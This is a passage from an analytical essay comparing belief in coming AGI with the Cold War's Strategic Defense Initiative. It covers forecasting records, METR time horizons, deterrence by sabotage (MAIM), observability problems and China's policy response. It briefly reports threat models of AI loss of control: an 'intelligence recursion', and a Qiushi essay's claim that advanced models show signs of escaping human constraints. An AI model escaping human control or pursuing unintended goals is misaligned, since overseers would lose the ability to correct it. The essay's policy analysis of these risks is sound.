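Private investors have a reason to check claims that Congress lacked, since they lose their own money if the claims are false. The Quincy Institute gives the example of Rebellion Defense, a military AI start-up once valued at $1 billion. It failed to win Pentagon money for its main product in 2023, its chief executive resigned, and taxpayers lost nothing. But investors can all make the same mistake, and Lindsay fears a crash in AI more than he fears superintelligence. A crash would show that companies had spent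 too much too early, which can happen even when the technology works.

Optimists about AI have recently had the better forecasting record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

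Some detailed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 75 percent, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. SDI's promoters missed by much more, since the defense that Abrahamson hoped to deploy around 2000 still does not exist. Eighteen good months do not cancel decades of overpromising by AI researchers, but they show how current methods perform, which the record of Strategic Computing does not.

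### What AI could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of recent progress is METR's time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

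Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use this result. The tasks measure software engineering, but many who share the graph take it to mean that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general. The November results give that objection some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

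The likely reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. This works very well where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show and people may disagree about it.

Answers that a computer can check are also better evidence than anything Livermore had for the X-ray laser. Teller's claims depended on measurements that only his laboratory could make. Someone who distrusts an AI company can run a program its public model wrote, or have a computer check the model's proof.

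Progress could also slow down. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power for training and human research labor to grow more slowly, so AI's own help with research would have to make up the difference. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this help is already considerable, but researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

### How evidence moves a base rate

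Someone who starts from SDI's failure should revise their view as such results come in, and arithmetic can show by how much. That failure justifies less initial doubt than it seems to. When nothing else is known, a rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will succeed by dividing the number of past successes plus one by the number of past cases plus two. One failure gives 1 in 3, and the four miracle weapons in The New Republic's list give 1 in 6. It takes eight failures in a row to bring the estimate down to 10 percent, and the rule assumes that nobody picked the cases because they failed.

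If the initial chance that AGI will arrive by some stated date is 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. If the test results so far are 20 times as likely when that claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the factor of 20.

Most honest disagreement is about that factor. Someone might give METR's time horizons a factor of 5 and the FrontierMath scores a factor of 4, then multiply them to get 20, which puts the chance that AGI is near at 69 percent. Multiplying is correct only if the two results are independent, and they may not be, since both show models excelling at tasks where a computer can check the answer. If the FrontierMath scores add nothing new, the factor stays at 5 and the chance is 36 percent. Failures on judgment tasks should also be included. If they are half as likely when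 AGI is near as when it isn't, they cut the factor from 20 to 10 and the chance from 69 percent to 53.

The initial probability still matters too. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises a probability of 2 percent only to 29 percent. Two people can therefore agree about every test and still disagree about AGI, but neither can reasonably ignore the tests. Almost no result would noticeably change Lindsay's estimate of "approximately zero," which is a reason to ask what evidence he would accept against it.

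Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised his views in this way, though without numbers. After METR's study of Anthropic, he thought it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that runaway progress would follow. Runaway progress requires better AI to do more research, more research labor to produce more results, and more results to make AI better still. He thought the study was good evidence for the first link but weaker evidence for the second, because research also needs computers for experiments, and a shortage of them could still slow progress.

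### Doubting AI and doubting military advantage

This evidence bears little on Fearon's argument. A model that proves theorems is very good at a task with fixed rules, but a missile shield has to work against people who change the rules. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same collection, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Fearon's argument would be just as strong if that forecast came true.

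People can therefore underestimate AI's abilities while overestimating its military consequences, or the reverse. Lindsay doubts that AGI will exist. Fearon allows that it may, but doubts that it would let its owner conquer or coerce a nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead for long enough to dominate. SDI is relevant mainly to Fearon's question, because it was an attempt to escape nuclear retaliation and AGI's boosters expect another such attempt to succeed.

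General superiority over an opponent is of little help if the opponent has nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The danger would be the same if AGI made the American economy several times larger. The United States would also have to fund and build any newly designed weapons and train its military to use them, and AGI could speed up these steps but not skip them.

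Fearon's conclusion does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An overwhelming advantage in hacking could also matter a great deal for a while, particularly if the victim did not know about it. He expects AGI to favor defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire, but he calls this a guess.

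His greatest worry is that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. A missile shield with 1,000 steps fails if any one of them does, which makes a perfect defense very unlikely. Attackers, however, need to succeed only once, so an attack can be likely even when each group will probably fail. To use invented figures, if 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

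## What belief in coming AGI does to rival states, 2023 to 2026

A government could go to war over AGI if it believed AGI would let a rival escape nuclear retaliation, even if Fearon is right that it would not. In another chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI could do from what leaders believe it could do. He argues that these beliefs matter more for stability than how near AGI is or what it would change.

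Mueller is mainly concerned with preventive attack, in which a country strikes because it expects to be weaker later. Such an attack has two preconditions, neither of which requires anyone to have built AGI. Competition over AI would have to give a government a reason to use force, most likely the fear that a rival was about to become far more powerful. Deterrence would also have to fail, so that the government preferred attacking to waiting.

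Mueller expects deterrence to keep preventing most major wars because the destruction they would cause is obvious. Cyberattacks and quiet sabotage are harder to deter, since the attacker may escape blame, and an attack that takes few resources can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. He therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell its military potential to a nervous rival. He concedes that the US government could do little to prevent overselling, because AI companies have more influence over expectations and want to attract investors.

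Washington has shown little restraint of its own. The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project to win an AGI competition with China. That July, President Trump said America "is going to win" the AI race, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage.

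### The uncertain years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. A country arms to protect itself, its rivals cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defense or attack, and they arm in response. AI makes this worse because much of the progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters, so nobody can count it as they count missiles. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge one another's systems.

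Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer if governments can track it using published test results, computing use and similar signs. She also hopes AGI itself would help by simulating crises and predicting how a rival would interpret a move.

Kreps's main historical example, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, does not fit this timing, because they all happened after the United States had built the atomic bomb. The bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty, because each side still had to guess what the other would do with its weapons. A close race may also reduce the openness that Kreps is counting on, since the leaders have more to hide. Brundage adds in his chapter that racing makes developers cut corners on safety.

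Her point about ambiguity still fits SDI, which affected Soviet policy most while nobody could say which of its technologies might work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this kind of fear to create stability. They argue that if one country raced to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade training runs, the long computations that produce a model, or even bomb data centers. A country that expected this would not try to dominate the others.

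Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. The resemblance is loose, because under MAIM a country would strike before a rival built the feared weapon rather than retaliate after an attack. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centers far from cities and some openness about what happens inside them.

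Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name one activity that would justify sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. They think such projects are easy to attack because they depend on fragile chip supplies, companies with lax security, and data centers too large and hot to bury easily.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that American officials seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. So officials may hold back even when they correctly foresee what a rival will build.

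Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against a bombing campaign than against the sabotage of a single training run. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no obvious moment to attack. He would rather both countries made their own AI projects hard to destroy and promised not to strike each other's.

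The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives a different reason for doubt. If the first country to build AGI gains an enormous advantage, each country may launch an unsafe system rather than let a rival go first. The threat of sabotage might then only make them hurry.

### What a rival can see

Sabotage deters only if each country can tell roughly what the other is doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that neither can. Spies can look for chips, computing power and data centers, but these are poor measures of progress. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, and American officials might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less than leading American ones, and senior officials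 from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when spies are usually right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are serious attempts at superintelligence. If spies correctly flag 90 percent of those and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest, they will flag 45 serious attempts and 95 other projects, so only about a third of the flagged projects will be serious attempts.

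Whether a government should attack on such evidence depends on how much it thinks it could lose. If it believes that losing the race would be twice as bad as the conflict an attack would start, it should attack only when it is more than 50 percent sure, so it would not attack on this evidence. If losing would be four times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 percent and it would attack, assuming the attack would work. Mueller's advice against overselling makes sense because a rival that expects AGI to bring permanent dominance needs less evidence before it strikes.

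Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create it. They think countries could add inspections and other checks over time. They also think an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. In their view, deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold either. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no country has shut down the American power grid.

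MAIM's proponents are right that the problem exists without MAIM, but their remedy still depends on solving it. Their comparison to the power grid also favors their case, because everyone can see a blackout, while an intelligence recursion would happen inside a company's computers. A vague threshold works better when both sides can see whether someone has crossed it.

A country that waits for proof of a rival's superintelligence may get the proof too late. Soviet leaders faced a milder version of this problem, because the United States would have needed years to launch the satellites for a missile shield, in plain view. The Soviet Union could prepare weapons against those satellites and wait.

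The incentives to mislead also differ. SDI officials gained by exaggerating their results, while a country that fears sabotage gains by hiding its progress. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI look worse than it is. American companies looking for investors still want to appear ahead. A Chinese analyst therefore has to allow for exaggeration in the companies' announcements and for concealment by both the companies and their government.

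### How China has responded

China's strategy documents do not explicitly set out AGI as a concept, according to Lu Chuanying of Tongji University. In a Tsinghua University collection, *The Development, Application and Governance of AI in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he describes an American path centered on ever more capable models and a Chinese path centered on applications and infrastructure. He says the Chinese state builds computing networks and opens up factories and public services to AI, without relying entirely on one technical route. If Chinese leaders had reacted to AGI as Soviet leaders first reacted to SDI, they might instead have announced a large program to match it.

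This approach predates the current talk of AGI. Lu traces its framework to a 2017 national plan, five years before ChatGPT. The government added policies to promote applications between 2022 and 2025, and a plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026. Much of this cannot have been a response to later American claims, just as the Soviet weapons projects that began before SDI cannot have been a response to it.

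In *China's AI Strategy* (published September 2025, translated by Paddy Stephens), Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University, is blunter about the difference. He compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's quest for immortality and says Chinese AI is more like an experienced craftsman who keeps improving in one trade after another. He admires a robotics company whose automated laboratories run experiments around the clock for drug and semiconductor firms. He wants China to win over developing countries with cheap, open models, "even at a loss if necessary".

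*From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) describes three leading models whose Chinese developers published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can download and run them. One of the three, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison in 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, and in some cases less than a tenth.

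But China has not ignored AGI. Di acknowledges that DeepSeek and some other companies are pursuing general-purpose AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully. He has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

Some Chinese researchers also responded directly to Trump's announcement of Stargate. Three months later, Li and Yang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *The Challenges and Lessons of the US "Stargate Project" for China's AI Development* (2025), which treated Stargate as a serious effort to speed up AGI and secure American technological dominance. Its many recommendations included more money for research. The Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the project that produced the paper, so the recommendations had a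 route to officials, but that doesn't show that funding increased as a result.

American export controls make it hard to tell whether Chinese spending reflects belief in AGI. The Biden administration imposed sweeping limits on chip sales in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer. The controls gave China good reason to pay for its own chips whether or not anyone in Beijing believed in AGI. To the extent that American officials imposed the controls because they expected AGI, their own belief changed Chinese behavior.

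### Beijing's warnings about losing control

On November 16, 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". He also quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on such risks in so authoritative an outlet.

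Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already given the *People's Daily* a similar warning. In Peng Fei's interview with him, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, he said that a small error in a superintelligence's goals could have catastrophic results. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, also covers loss of control, according to Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI policy specialist interviewed in *If AI Has a 20 Percent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (Zhang, 2026).

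Soviet leaders feared that SDI would work and give the United States an advantage, a fear that gives a country a reason to catch up with its rival or sabotage it. Qing Yuan warns about AI that no government controls, including AI made in China. That fear gives a country a reason to cooperate, and Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage these risks alone. The same essay also shows the older kind of rivalry, accusing "certain countries" of using export controls to split the AI industry.

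*Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), by the editors of *Qiushi*, recommends keeping AI under human control while leaving companies room to experiment. The editors fear losing control of AI but have not proposed a pause. They suggest that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. As jacquesthibs points out, China's account of the meeting gives little more detail.

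### A new Star Wars?

Chinese commentators have long known the argument that an arms race ruined the Soviet Union. In 2011 Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, spoke of learning from that race. Huang (2011) took the remark as a threat to China in *Gates Should Learn Lessons from Cold War*, a commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po. Someone who knows this history could easily suspect that Washington was promoting AGI to make China harm itself by overspending.

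Di's argument partly resembles this suspicion. He thinks AI may never surpass people in everything, and he advises China to compete in a different, cheaper way, much as Soviet engineers did after 1986. But he treats the Americans' belief that AI will do so as sincere, and he expects them to suffer for it when their AI bubble bursts, probably before 2031.

Other Chinese scholars read the race differently. In *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, Su and Jia (2025) argue that viewing US-China competition in Cold War terms oversimplifies the world and leaves out other countries and organizations. They also think comparing AI with nuclear technology hides differences in how the two work. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu calls both countries' approaches rational choices under uncertainty. Li and Yang saw Stargate as a real challenge and wanted China to meet it.

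One weakness in the idea of a trap is that a Chinese data center can run factories and hospitals even if AGI never comes, whereas the Soviet Union got little of use from Skif. China could still spend too much. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduced Di's essay to English readers, thinks the country may have an AI bubble of its own, though its economy tolerates inefficiency and low profits. American investors are paying for most of the data centers, and they may be more likely than China to exhaust themselves by buying too many.

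Di's doubts about the technology have held up less well than his commercial advice. He suggested in 2025 that progress might slow as it neared superintelligence and never reach it. The test results of 2026 show no sign of that slowdown, though they do not settle whether superintelligence will arrive.

### The Soviet conditions applied to China

SDI influenced Soviet policy as long as nobody could prove it would fail, Soviet industry gained from the alarm, and Soviet leaders had no affordable response. The uncertainty about AGI is at least as great. No Chinese scientist can prove that American companies will fail to build it, and steady progress in AI makes it riskier to dismiss than SDI's X-ray laser was. But people in China can try existing models, so the remaining dispute is about what future models will be able to do.

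Chinese AI companies and research institutes can use the American race to ask for money, as Li and Yang's paper illustrates, but this domestic pressure is weaker than it was in the Soviet Union. Soviet weapons designers had to persuade only the state, while most Chinese AI companies, according to Di, earn their revenue from customers, who want tools that work now.

The biggest difference between China and the Soviet Union of 1985 is that China already has a response it can afford. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might act as a "fast follower", letting American companies find the way to AGI and then applying the technology more effectively. They would have little reason to sabotage research they hoped to copy. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applications matter as much as having the best model, not a moment of decisive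 disadvantage.

But a follower has to be able to catch up. If an American company automated its research and kept the resulting models to itself, China might fall further behind each month and have nothing to copy. Chinese leaders who expected this would be in much the same position as Soviet leaders were before they settled on countermeasures. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage in this situation.

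### Could AGI be a bluff?

The United States would struggle to fool China about AI that is already on sale, because outsiders can test it against Chinese models, as in the rankings that Zhou cites. A company that claimed an ability its AI lacked would soon disappoint its customers and make its rivals skeptical.

Deception is easier when claims concern unreleased models or future dates. A company could claim to have a private system that does research by itself, and outsiders would struggle to check. But the lie would also mislead American investors, much as a staged hit in the Homing Overlay Experiment would have misled Congress. To arrange the deception, the government would need the company to cooperate, and competing companies would have reason to expose the claim.

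If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes how governments would behave, a state that falsely convinced its rivals it had superintelligence could provoke sabotage or missile strikes, and end up worse off than if they hadn't believed it. Governments would then be more tempted to hide a real breakthrough than to fake one.

Companies can still mislead a rival state without planning to. When a chief executive gives investors too early a date for AGI, analysts in Beijing hear it too, and the executive may sincerely believe it.

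### Telling a response to claims from a response to results

The effect of AGI claims on China is hard to isolate because the claims coincide with actual advances in AI. DeepSeek released R1 in the same month that Trump announced Stargate. A Chinese official who asked for more AI money that spring might have been worried by the American plan or encouraged by the Chinese model. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two responses.

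| Evidence | Suggests a response to claims | Suggests a response to demonstrated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Policy changes after speeches and funding announcements | Policy changes after model releases and test results |
| Purchases | Projects that pay off only if AGI arrives | Projects that pay off with existing AI |
| Internal reports | Officials cite American forecasts | Officials cite their own tests |
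| A missed date | Spending falls when AGI does not arrive | Spending continues while models keep improving |

By these standards, Li and Yang were responding to a claim, since Stargate was still mostly a plan. China's push for AI in factories looks more like a response to what AI can already do. Qing Yuan's essay responds to both, citing AI-driven attacks on water and power systems in 2026 as well as an intelligence explosion, which is a forecast.

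Military programs are harder to classify. Zhou cites foreign press reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. China could expand its own military AI in response without expecting AGI. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that each country treats the other's new deployments as pressure to invest more, even though Beijing says it will not join an AI arms race.

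Even preparations to sabotage American data centers would be weak evidence that Beijing believed in superintelligence. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and cyber forces routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Documents showing why Chinese leaders approved such preparations would be much better evidence. In the Soviet case, historians had to wait for Kataev's papers to get evidence of that kind.
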